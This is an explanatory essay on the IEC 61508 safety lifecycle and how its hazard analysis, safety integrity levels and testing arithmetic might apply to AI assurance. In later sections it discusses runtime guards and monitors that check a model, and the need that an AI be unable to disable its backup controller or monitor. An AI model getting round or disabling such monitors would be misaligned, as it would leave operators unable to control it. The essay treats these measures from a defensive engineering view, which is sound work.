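# The IEC 61508 safety lifecycle as a template for AI development assurance

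## How the IEC 61508 safety lifecycle works

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people and the environment from dangerous equipment. It covers railway signalling, anti-lock brakes and emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants. The standard organises safety work as a lifecycle, an ordered set of activities, each with defined inputs and outputs, that runs from the first concept of a machine or plant to its decommissioning. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has cited the standard as one source of rigorous development techniques for AI. How well the lifecycle would fit an AI model depends on what it requires of engineers.

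Before the 1980s, most protective systems ran on electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety work. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists their objections. A software fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. Software was also easy to change, and each change could introduce a new fault. The profession also had no accepted way of developing safety-critical software. IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998 and replaced it with the second, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Four of its seven parts, covering the lifecycle, hardware, software and definitions, are mandatory for anyone who claims compliance. The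 other three give guidance and worked methods.

IEC intended the standard partly as a basis for other standards. IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants and ISO 26262 for cars, and the machinery, nuclear and railway industries have their own versions. In practice, a manufacturer certifies a pressure sensor or a controller to IEC 61508, and a plant owner then assembles certified products under IEC 61511. The European particle physics laboratory CERN also adapted the lifecycle to protect the Large Hadron Collider from the energy stored in its beams and magnets. Todd and Kwiatkowski (2016), in *Risk and Machine Protection for Stored Magnetic and Beam Energies*, describe that adaptation as less rigorous than the original, since no law required it.

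### Equipment under control and safety functions

The standard starts from the equipment under control, which is the machine, plant or process that creates the danger. An ordinary control system runs this equipment day to day. A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises.

In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, a circuit must cut the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. This is the safety function, and a second requirement sets how dependable it must be. That requirement applies to the whole chain of switch, circuit, motor and brake. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such protective systems working correctly. It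 includes a heat sensor that switches off a motor before it burns. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not part of functional safety because it does not detect the heat or respond to it.

The standard does not cover hazards that come from the protective electronics themselves, such as electric shock. It also covers the human factors of design only lightly, even though a person can be part of a safety system.

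### The sixteen phases

According to Lundteigen, the plant owner is responsible for all 16 phases but often hires an engineering company for phases 1 to 12. Manufacturers of protective devices work mainly in phases 9 and 10.

**Concept, scope, and hazard and risk analysis (phases 1 to 3).** These phases concern the dangerous equipment and its ordinary control system, before anyone has designed a protective system. The team gathers information on the equipment, its surroundings and the applicable law, and sets the boundary of the analysis. It then identifies hazards (conditions that can lead to harm) and estimates the risk of each hazardous event from its likelihood and severity. A late draft of the first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), requires the analysis to cover faults, rare modes of operation and reasonably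 foreseeable misuse. The 2010 edition adds malevolent and unauthorised actions. Process plants commonly use a hazard and operability study, a workshop in which designers, operators and maintenance staff go through the plant section by section. They combine a property such as pressure or flow with guidewords such as "no", "more" or "reverse", and ask what would happen.

The result is a written analysis that the organisation must maintain until decommissioning. Later discoveries can reopen it. In IEC's example, the team has considered a valve failing open or closed, and then the detailed design reveals that the valve can also oscillate, and that oscillation starts a new chain of events.

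Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, argues that parts of the rail and aviation industries neglect this stage. They study how often the protective system might fail but pay too little attention to how much risk it has to remove. Analysing failures alone cannot establish that the whole system is safe, because a very reliable safety function may still reduce risk too little. At a pedestrian crossing, for instance, Fowler takes the flow of traffic as the equipment under control, so the analysis considers the cars before the crossing lights.

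**Safety requirements and their allocation (phases 4 and 5).** In phase 4 the team uses the hazard analysis to write a safety function for each hazardous event and work out the necessary risk reduction, without choosing a technology. For the crossing, Fowler's requirement is to keep pedestrians and moving traffic apart in time or in space, which a signal, a footbridge or a bypass could each satisfy.

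In phase 5 the team divides the required risk reduction among the protective systems. Lundteigen gives the example of a tank that would overpressure once a year without protection, when its owner tolerates this only once in 1,000 years. An electronic shutdown function reduces the frequency by a factor of 100, and a mechanical relief valve provides the remaining factor of 10. The factors can be multiplied only if the two systems fail independently. The 1997 draft therefore requires different technologies, physical separation, and no common power supply or maintenance procedure whose failure could disable both. Otherwise, the team must show by analysis that the dependence is small enough.

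Each electronic safety function leaves phase 5 with a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades of dependability. For a function that faces a demand less than once a year on average, the grades correspond to these bands:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 |

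For functions that act more often, or continuously, the bands are in dangerous failures per hour instead. The bottom of the SIL 4 band is the lowest figure anyone may claim for a single electronic system, and IEC regards it as the limit of what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. An independent assessor typically reviews the work soon after the allocation, once a first specification exists.

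**Planning (phases 6 to 8).** While design goes on, the team uses the overall safety requirements to write three plans, covering operation and maintenance, validation, and installation and commissioning. The validation plan states who will carry out the validation, which operating modes it will cover and the criteria for passing and failing, so nobody can choose the criteria after seeing the results. The people who will run and maintain the plant must agree to the operation and maintenance plan.

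**Realisation (phases 9 to 11).** In phase 9, engineers turn the allocated requirements into a detailed specification for the electronic safety systems, and in phase 10 they build those systems. Phase 11 covers other measures, such as the relief valve, whose design the standard leaves to other rules. Software has its own lifecycle within phase 10. Developers move from specification to architecture, modules and code, then test the modules, the assembled program and finally the whole against the specification. Realisation ends with confirmation that each system meets its specification. For products on general sale, an outside certifier, such as one of the German TÜV companies, usually checks the evidence and issues the certificate.

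**Installation and validation (phases 12 and 13).** Engineers install and commission the systems according to the plans, then validate them together, on site, against the overall requirements from phase 4. Validation extends well beyond the hardware. *Controlling Risks* (2012), a set of USPAS course slides on accelerator safety, includes checking whether maintenance procedures exist and whether the operators have been trained. Under IEC 61511, an independent assessment must take place before start-up.

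Phases 14 to 16 cover operation, modification and decommissioning. Operation often lasts 10 to 30 years. Staff follow the maintenance plan, test and repair the safety functions, and record what failed and when. IEC 61511 requires further independent assessments at regular intervals, for example every five years. Phase 15 starts with a modification request, and the work returns to whichever earlier phase the change affects. Phase 16 starts with a decommissioning request and is meant to keep functional safety adequate during and after dismantling. An assessor can review the preparations for this phase too.

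### Management, verification and independent assessment

Three kinds of work accompany the phases throughout, although the standard's diagram of the lifecycle omits them to keep the picture simple.

Management of functional safety means deciding who is responsible for each phase and making sure they are competent. It also covers the analysis of dangerous incidents, periodic audits and configuration management, which identifies every hardware and software item and keeps unauthorised ones out of service.

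Verification checks that the output of each phase meets the requirements set by its inputs, whereas overall validation checks the finished systems against the safety requirements. A team could verify every phase correctly and still fail validation, for instance if the systems work separately but interfere with one another on site.

A functional safety assessment is an independent, evidence-based judgement of whether the work has achieved functional safety. The standard sets minimum levels of independence for the assessors, with one table for phases 9 and 10 and another for most other phases. According to Lundteigen, one or two people usually prepare for a few days, read a selection of the main documents, and spend a day or two on site asking questions. They check whether the methods were suitable and whether the team has overlooked anything. Because the assessors spot-check the analysis rather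 than repeat it, much still depends on the quality of the team's own verification.

The 1997 draft also lets an organisation follow a lifecycle other than the 16-phase one, provided that it specifies the alternative during planning and still meets every objective and requirement.

### Random and systematic failure

A random failure is a hardware failure caused by wear or chance, such as a valve sticking or a sensor burning out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but engineers can measure the failure rate across thousands of similar parts. From those rates they can calculate how often a safety function will be unavailable when needed.

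A systematic failure comes from a flaw in specification, design or procedure, and can be eliminated only by correcting that flaw. All software faults are systematic, because software does not wear out. If a program contains a wrong threshold, every copy will fail whenever the triggering condition occurs, so adding a second identical controller gives no protection against this fault. Testing helps, but according to IEC's guide, these systems are usually too complex to test all possible behaviour.

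IEC therefore states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", and the standard prescribes ways of working instead. In one of its many tables of techniques, reproduced by Lundteigen, documentation of every development step is mandatory at all four levels, with the required thoroughness rising from low at SIL 1 to high at SIL 4. Dividing the design into small modules with well-defined interfaces is highly recommended, so a developer who leaves it out must explain why. Developers must also use at least one measure from a list that includes inspections, simulation and formal methods (mathematical specification of the design). For software written from scratch, the standard discourages features that are hard to verify, such as pointers and recursion.

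A team that meets all the requirements may claim that its safety function has reached the target failure figure. This claim is partly a convention. Its hardware part is backed by a calculation, but its software part rests only on industry's experience that disciplined development leaves few serious faults. Nobody has shown by measurement that a program developed to SIL 3 fails a tenth as often as one developed to SIL 2.

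The standard also requires a minimum amount of redundancy, to guard against optimistic failure rates in the hardware calculation. A simple, well-understood device may be used without redundancy at SIL 2 if at least 60% of its failures are safe or detected. A programmable device for which that figure is at least 60% but below 90% may be used without redundancy only at SIL 1. Manufacturers can instead rely on field history, but the certification company exida suggests 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications. A thousand devices running continuously would take 3.4 years to accumulate that, and a software upgrade can make the data invalid.

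### A worked example

Suppose that engineers expect dangerous overpressure in a vessel 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, and that the owner will tolerate an unprotected overpressure 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years. A shutdown function stands between the two. The largest fraction of demands on which it may fail is

0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002,

which lies in the SIL 2 band.

The failures that matter most are dangerous ones that give no sign of themselves, such as a shutdown valve that has stuck open. Suppose that these occur at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about once in 285 years. Such a fault stays in place until someone carries out a proof test, a periodic test of the function that reveals hidden faults. Just after a test the probability that the function is out of action is close to zero. It then grows almost in a straight line, reaching rate × interval just before the next test,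 so the average is half of that:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ rate × test interval / 2.

If the function is tested every year (8,760 hours), the result is 4 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.00175, which meets the target. If it is tested every two years, the result doubles to about 0.0035 and the function misses its target, even though its components are unchanged. That result is still within the SIL 2 band, so the SIL 2 label alone would not show the problem. The vessel would suffer an unprotected overpressure about once in 2,850 years, while the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years.

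The formula assumes a single channel, a test that finds every fault, and quick repair. It also covers only random failures, so the team must still satisfy the rules on redundancy and development techniques.

Even the passing design has little margin. The target of 0.002 allows at most 10,000 hours between tests, so running a yearly test eight weeks late would invalidate the claim. A failure rate 15% higher than assumed, or overpressures 15% more frequent, would also invalidate it. For this reason the standard requires the operating organisation to compare the failure and demand rates it observes with those assumed in the design. If they have drifted, the organisation has to test more often, replace equipment or redesign the function.

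## Why Khlaaf and Dobbe say that testing a model does not show it is safe

AI developers seldom have evidence comparable to the failure rates and proof tests of a shutdown valve. Much of their evidence comes from model evaluation, which tests a model's outputs or abilities, usually before release and apart from any particular use. Heidy Khlaaf and Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argue that such tests cannot show that a model is safe. They draw on separate traditions, Khlaaf on MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, and Dobbe on the work of the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson.

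### Intent, failure and operating domain

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) first distinguishes requirements from safety. A requirement states what a system should do for the people who want it. Safety means that the system does not harm people, property or the environment. A system can cause harm even when it does what its designers wanted. Khlaaf treats value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values, as another requirement. A developer who shows that a model behaves as intended therefore still has to assess what harm that behaviour could cause.

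Aviation provides some evidence for this. Daniels and Tudor (2022) report in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that nobody has traced the loss of a passenger aircraft in service to software that met the aviation standard DO-178B but failed to implement its requirements. Several accidents involved software that correctly followed unsafe requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. Showing that an AI model is safe is harder, because AI models often fail to meet their requirements as well.

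Khlaaf objects to some AI auditors' use of failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and draw on measured failure rates. Software failures are systematic, so there is no such rate to measure, and studying parts individually overlooks harm that arises from interactions between them. Khlaaf also objects to the AI industry's use of "red teaming". In cybersecurity, the term means a staged attack that tests how well an organisation detects and responds to intruders. AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing, a verification technique.

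The third step is the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. General-purpose models usually come without such a description. Without one, Khlaaf says, evaluating their safety is intractable because they have too many possible uses, each with its own risks. The proposed remedy is a separate risk assessment for every intended use.

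The 737 MAX also shows the risk of applying evidence from one domain to another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing told regulators that the new subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots.

### Khlaaf's risk assessment

Assessors using Khlaaf's method describe the operating domain under five headings:

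- application, such as law, finance or human health
- users and agents, from end users to the people whose data trained the model
- vector, the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, such as a sensor, the training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, race or disability
- assets, including data, computing power and money

The team then works through the combinations and writes an entry for each hazard they find. They give each entry a severity from 1 (catastrophic, which includes death) to 4 (minor) and a frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable), which together form a risk index such as 1A or 3D. They propose mitigations, which become safety requirements, then score the hazard again and repeat this until no undesirable risk remains.

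Khlaaf's template contains this entry for a program that classifies images of skin:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | System design, model training |
| Hazard | The dataset does not properly represent some groups |
| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin |
| Application | Human health |
| Users and agents | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
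| Asset | Data |
| Possible effect | The classifier misses a skin cancer or labels it benign |
| Risk index | 2B (critical, probable) |

The entry is far more specific than an overall accuracy score, which could hide the problem if most of the test images showed white skin. But the severity rating of 2 is hard to defend. A missed skin cancer can kill, and death belongs in severity 1, yet Khlaaf does not explain the choice. The likelihood rating of B has even less support, because Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood outside the paper's scope and says it will need new techniques from fields ranging from machine learning to social science.

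The entry also contains no mitigation and no second score. If a hospital added images of darker skin to the training data and wanted to lower the rating to 2D, "remote", it would have to test the classifier on patients like its own. So Khlaaf's method still needs testing, but by then the hospital knows which hazard it is testing for and in which population.

It is also difficult to make an assessment complete. Khlaaf lists 19 protected characteristics, seven kinds of asset, eight main types of user and six main vectors, which gives 19 × 7 × 8 × 6 = 6,384 combinations for a single application. Most would be trivial, but the method has no rule for deciding which ones an assessor may skip.

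Khlaaf also does not think that developers could solve the problem by following the techniques in IEC 61508, which rely on engineers being able to determine what a program does through its design. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so the techniques alone will not adequately eliminate failures. Khlaaf still recommends them for the ordinary software around a model, where a simple coding error has caused uncontrolled acceleration in an autonomous system.

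Khlaaf discusses IEC 61508 more directly in *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, a submission to a US government agency. Khlaaf quotes the standard's definition of an audit to argue that AI auditors must be independent, and names the standard among the basic practices that AI developers neglect. The submission also calls for compliance with existing standards throughout a system's lifecycle, although Khlaaf considers such processes too rigorous for AI applications that are not mission-critical. The submission does not ask developers to adopt the 16 phases of the IEC 61508 lifecycle, and neither does Dobbe, so anyone who offers that lifecycle as a template for AI goes further than Khlaaf and Dobbe do.

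### Safety as a property of the system in use

Leveson's system safety treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, procedures and management. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, beginning with the claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) illustrates both points. Facial recognition can identify people accurately and still help malicious users marginalise them. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, yet flying remains safe because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

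The 2025 text responds to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts define safety largely as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this is a definition of reliability. Whether a harmful output leads to an accident depends on who receives it, what they can do with it, and what else in the system would catch the error. Kroll and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks and alignment. They accept that good results are necessary for responsible design, but argue that these are properties of a component and cannot establish safety by themselves.

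A fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, which Dobbe discusses in the earlier chapter, gives some support to both sides. US investigators found that the car's automation could not identify a truck crossing its path, which a test of the component could have revealed. They also found that the design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the automation in ways the manufacturer warned against. No test of the vision system would have revealed this second problem, because it arose from how the driver and the car interacted.

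Dobbe also calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggests simpler models for many safety-critical uses. This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. If an unreliable forecast can be part of a safe flight, an unreliable general-purpose model could be part of a safe system, provided that something else catches its errors. Dobbe's argument does show that nobody can tell whether such a system is safe by examining the model alone.

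### Where Leveson and IEC 61508 disagree

IEC 61508 derives a SIL for each safety function from a tolerable frequency of accidents. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, says this approach was new at the time. Engineers had previously tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, a task that had come to seem endless.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) defines risk by how effectively a system's controls enforce its safety constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. A constraint might be that the pressure in a reactor must never exceed a certain value. The analyst then asks what could lead an operator, a program or a manager to break it. Leveson does not mention IEC 61508, but this definition of risk is incompatible with the standard's. Dobbe sides with Leveson, arguing that a low overall probability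 can conceal dangerous situations that nobody has described or guarded against.

Leveson's main example is an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands in 2014. While operators were restarting a reactor, a chemical reaction that everyone had believed impossible began to produce gas. An automatic protection system shut the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. Pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. No protective device had failed, and a calculation of the probability of failure on demand would count the closing of the outlet as a success.

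A supporter of IEC 61508 could reply that its hazard analysis exists to find such flaws, and that the standard is not meant to measure them. Ladkin (2020) writes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that the standard instead gives software a "systematic capability", a non-numerical grade of its suitability for a given SIL. The remaining disagreement is about whether to start from a tolerable frequency at all, and whether the usual methods of hazard analysis find the right hazards.

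Leveson cites a comparison of two hazard analyses at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a hazard and operability study that produced 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing of the fire, found the flaw with less than half as many people and in less than half the time. It used STPA, a method based on Leveson's theory, in which analysts map who controls what and look for unsafe control actions. The result is striking, but it comes from one plant, and Leveson developed the method that did better. It is also little evidence about numerical targets, since a team could use STPA to find hazards and then assign a SIL to each safety function.

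Khlaaf's risk index combines severity with frequency, which makes her approach closer to IEC 61508 than to Leveson's. Khlaaf and Dobbe therefore agree that model evaluation is insufficient but disagree about how to express the remaining risk.

### Risk thresholds and military use

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that society must decide how much risk it accepts before anyone can judge a system safe. They cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target of 0.1. They write that AI companies, by contrast, promise that their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number or a definition.

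Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with the military use of foundation models, large models that developers train for general tasks and others adapt to many uses. Military engineers normally test a system against the requirements of its mission, and Khlaaf and Myers West call capability evaluations and red teaming a weak substitute. They cite the Israeli military's use of such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence of poor accuracy in Arabic. Transcription and translation errors can pass into other systems that help select targets. A commander could learn very little from a general benchmark score about how often this happens.

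Much of the paper concerns the motives of AI companies and the idea of an arms race with China, but the engineering argument does not depend on either. Its weakness is that Khlaaf and Myers West offer the SIL table as an example of risk thresholds, although a SIL grades one protective function and does not state how much harm is tolerable. They also want numerical thresholds for foundation models, though Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that nobody could yet quantify these systems' failures the way engineers do for control systems. Together, these positions would keep foundation models out of high-stakes uses until measurement improves, a result Khlaaf and Myers West might well welcome for the selection of targets.

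### How many tests would be enough

Some of the argument can be put into numbers. The shutdown function in the earlier pressure-vessel example could fail on at most 0.002 of demands. Suppose that an AI model had to meet the same target, and that it passes every test. If its true probability of failure is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true figure is below p, this chance must be no more than 0.05, so

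n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For p = 0.002, that is about 1,500 trials. A table in a guidance annex to IEC 61508 is based on the same arithmetic. As Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, a program needs 300 demands without failure for SIL 1, 3,000 for SIL 2, 30,000 for SIL 3 and 300,000 for SIL 4. These figures are for the strict end of each band.

A developer can put 1,500 questions to a model in an afternoon, so running enough trials is not difficult at this level. It is much harder to meet the formula's assumptions that the trials are independent and represent real use. Suppose that the test set omits a kind of demand that makes up 1% of real use, and that the model fails on a fifth of those demands. Those failures alone bring the failure rate to the limit of 0.002, and adding more trials of the old kind would not reveal them. To draw a representative sample, the developer has to know who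 will use the model and for what, which Khlaaf's operating domain would specify. Even with such a sample, the formula does not hold if users search for a failure and then repeat it.

Failures and updates increase the number of trials needed. One failure in 1,500 trials raises the 95% upper limit to about 0.0032, above the target of 0.002. If the developer then corrects the model, the count returns to zero, because any change to the software invalidates the earlier trials unless someone can show that it does not affect them. A developer who changes the model every month would need to run 18,000 trials a year to support the 0.002 claim, and 3.6 million a year to support a claim at the strict end of SIL 4.

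Daniels and Tudor reject even this use of statistics for most software. They describe a program with a counter that runs correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. Other engineers reply that nobody knows when a triggering input will arrive, so failures look random from outside and statistics apply. Whether statistics apply to an AI model probably depends on its type. A skin classifier with fixed parameters treats each image separately, which is close to the simple case where Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption might hold. An AI agent that keeps notes and alters files is more like the program with the counter, because its earlier tasks can affect later ones.

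### The case for evaluating models

There are good reasons to test the model itself for dangers covered by the International AI Safety Report, including help with cyber attacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. A model that can find and exploit security flaws has that ability whether a company sells it as a coding assistant or as a tutor. The company selling the tutor would probably not include network intrusion in its hazard analysis, and may have nobody who could test for it. The developer can test once for all later users. An operating domain offers little protection here, because it describes the intended use, and a criminal with a stolen copy can ignore it.

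Harm can also occur before there is a product, for example if someone steals a model during development or the developer lets it work on internal systems before evaluation is finished. An assessment done only once the model has an intended use on the market would be too late to prevent such harm.

Khlaaf and Myers West answer that many of these capabilities are speculative, that misuse is an old problem with any technology, and that capability evaluations do not identify hazards in a specific context. The first objection has some force against claims about what a model might secretly intend, but none against a test in which a model breaks into a computer network. One success proves that the ability exists, whereas 1,500 failed attempts do not show that a more skilled user would also fail. Evaluations therefore provide much better grounds for restricting a model than for trusting it.

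Khlaaf concedes part of this case in the submission to the US government. A risk assessment normally requires some knowledge of what a system can do and how it fails. That knowledge is incomplete for large language models, so Khlaaf accepts that evaluation may have to come before the risk assessment, though with benchmarks specific to the application. The method can also cover harm before release if assessors treat the developer's offices as a place of use. The users would then be the company's staff, and the assets would include its computers and the model.

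Functional safety already uses evidence about components. A pressure sensor may have a certificate, for example, but the plant's owner must still do a hazard analysis. A hospital's engineers could use a model evaluation in a similar way, to learn which abilities and weaknesses to consider. They would still have to find out what happens when a doctor relies on a wrong answer.

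## Applying the lifecycle to the design and training of a model

IEC 61508 separates dangerous equipment from the safety functions that guard against it, and an AI model could be either. If the model creates the danger, engineers analyse what it could do and build protection around it. Using the model as the protection is much harder, because engineers then have to show that it will act correctly when needed, and the rules on SILs and development techniques apply to the model itself.

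ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that relates AI to IEC 61508, covers three cases:

- AI inside a safety function
- conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls
- AI as a tool for developing safety functions

A camera that stops a saw when it recognises a hand is AI inside a safety function. A pressure switch on a reactor with a learned controller is a conventional safety function for AI-controlled equipment. A language model that writes code for a shutdown controller is a development tool. This last use is the easiest to fit into IEC 61508, because the standard already has rules for such tools and engineers can review and test the generated code like any other code.

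### Where a chatbot fits

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and reorders prescriptions. A filter blocks dangerous advice, and an access limit stops the chatbot from ordering more than the prescribed dose. The model takes the place of the ordinary control system, and the equipment under control is the ordering service and whatever else the model can affect. The access limit is a few lines of ordinary code, so it is a conventional safety function. The filter is probably a trained model, so the pharmacy would have to assure it as AI inside a safety function.

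The developer would also train the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Under IEC 61508, engineers should first make the design inherently safe, then add protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. Training a model to refuse is closest to inherently safe design, but ISO/IEC covers only the use of AI in protective devices and offers no method for this step.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that the company and government safety frameworks they examined reduce risk by adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They recommend guards, which are simpler, better-tested components that check the model's behaviour while it runs. However, a guard needs something definite to check. It can easily compare a medicine order with a prescription, but a paragraph of medical advice is harder to check because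 its safety depends on the patient's illness and other medicines.

### Using a model without proving it safe

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) argues that engineers can often show that a system is safe without showing that the AI inside it is safe. In the paper's example, a car uses AI for adaptive cruise control, while radar and simple rules prevent collisions. If the AI misjudges a gap, the collision system intervenes. The paper treats the AI's error as a reliability problem, which needs much less rigorous evidence than a safety problem.

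Engineers who replace a plant's existing controller with AI can keep the old controller as a backup. A monitor watches the state of the plant and returns control to the old controller if the AI performs badly. If the plant also has an independent safety function, engineers only have to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with it. If it has none, they must show that the monitor reacts early enough, that the old controller can recover from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable the old controller. This works only if the plant's state changes slowly enough. Both designs allow the AI to keep learning in service because the safety argument does not depend on how the AI works internally.

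An independent safety function is a less complete solution than Winther and Fredriksen suggest. In the earlier pressure-vessel example, overpressure threatened once a decade, and the shutdown function failed on about 0.00175 of demands. If a learned controller caused overpressure once every two years and the shutdown function were unchanged, there would be 0.5 × 0.00175 = 0.000875 unprotected overpressures a year. That is about one every 1,140 years, but the owner tolerates only one every 5,000. The shutdown function would have to reach SIL 3 to meet that target. The monitor therefore matters to safety even with an independent shutdown function, because it limits how often the AI puts the vessel in danger.

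Winther and Fredriksen discuss physical systems and leave out the interaction between people and AI. Their approach would suit an AI agent that operates machinery within hard limits. It suits an AI that gives advice less well, because a backup controller cannot withdraw advice after a patient has acted on it.

### Matching the early phases to training

Each early phase has a rough counterpart in the development of a model:

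| Phase | What IEC 61508 expects | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A defined system and a written analysis of its hazards | Choosing the intended uses, then deciding which data to collect or leave out |
| Requirements and allocation | A safety function for each hazardous event, with a SIL | Rules for the model's behaviour, limits on its errors, and requirements for the data |
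| Realisation | A design divided into modules that engineers can trace to requirements | Pre-training on a large body of data, then fine-tuning on a smaller, chosen set |
| Verification | A check of each phase's output against its inputs | Checks of the data, and tests on examples kept out of training |

Hazard analysis often comes too late to influence pre-training. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of critical systems, such as flight controls, into eight steps, from describing the environment to assembling the final safety case. They consider specification and verification difficult for any machine-learning system. For foundation models, the five steps before specification are difficult too, because the developer does not know what product will use the model. By the time the pharmacy lists its hazards, the developer has already chosen the training data, so the hazards can be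 addressed only through fine-tuning and the surrounding system.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers analyse a range of representative uses in advance, including everyday ones, because a minor risk may become intolerable when repeated on a vast scale. Such an analysis could guide data selection. A developer who expected medical questions, for example, could look for outdated dosing tables in the data and remove them.

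The requirements phase depends on someone being able to write down what a safety function must do. Developers often choose machine learning because nobody can write this down completely. For example, no engineer can list every pattern of pixels that makes up a hand, so examples replace part of the specification, and a case missing from the examples may be missing from the specification too. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes mobile robots that must steer around people and vehicles in an open work yard. If the engineers overlook one kind of moving object, a robot could follow its specification and still make an unsafe manoeuvre.

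Allocation is also difficult because learned components may not fail independently. Two filters that each miss one dangerous message in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. If the second filter also missed half of the dangerous messages that the first missed, which is plausible when both learned from similar data, together they would miss one in 200. Bloomfield and Rushby expect using different components to improve safety but consider it very difficult to show by how much.

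In the realisation phase, developers can apply the standard's techniques to the program that trains the model. The same techniques cannot be applied in the same way to the trained network because, as Khlaaf noted, its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. In ordinary code, a reviewer can find the module that enforces a pressure limit and test it alone. In a large network, many parameters contribute to each answer, and nobody can point to the part that implements the requirement "never recommend a double dose". Fine-tuning on examples of the right behaviour may also change other behaviour.

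Verification then depends mainly on testing from outside, through random tests, red teaming and robustness checks. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods give very low confidence. *Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications*, a paper from the French industrial-risk institute INERIS, concludes that IEC 61508 is unsuitable for algorithms as complex as those machine learning can produce. It proposes a new safety lifecycle, a minimum level of transparency, and evidence of robustness from formal verification, testing and new metrics. The car industry now has such a lifecycle and some of the robustness evidence. A minimum level of transparency is harder to set, especially for a network with billions of parameters.

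### Counting AI errors as random failures

Test results also need a target, and IEC 61508 has no accepted failure rate for learned behaviour, because it treats all software faults as systematic. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that many machine-learning models are statistical models, so a certain proportion of their outputs will be wrong. They propose that engineers count these errors as random failures and reserve part of the safety function's failure budget for them.

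Braband and Schäbe illustrate this with a system that sorts objects by a single measurement. Suppose that an alarm sounds when a reading exceeds 3, and that readings in dangerous conditions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability of missing a dangerous condition is

Φ(3 − 6) = Φ(−3) ≈ 0.00135,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The engineers, however, have to estimate the mean from a sample. If it is really 5.5, the probability is Φ(−2.5), or about 0.0062, more than four times as high. An image classifier works with thousands of measurements, and nobody knows the true shape of their distribution.

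The failure budget for a model is also small. The pressure vessel's shutdown function is allowed to fail on 0.002 of demands, and its hardware accounts for 0.00175. That leaves 0.00025 for a model, or one error in 4,000 demands. Adler and Klaes reported in 2022 that models for common classification tasks generally made between one error in ten and one in 1,000. Even the best of these would have four times the allowed error rate.

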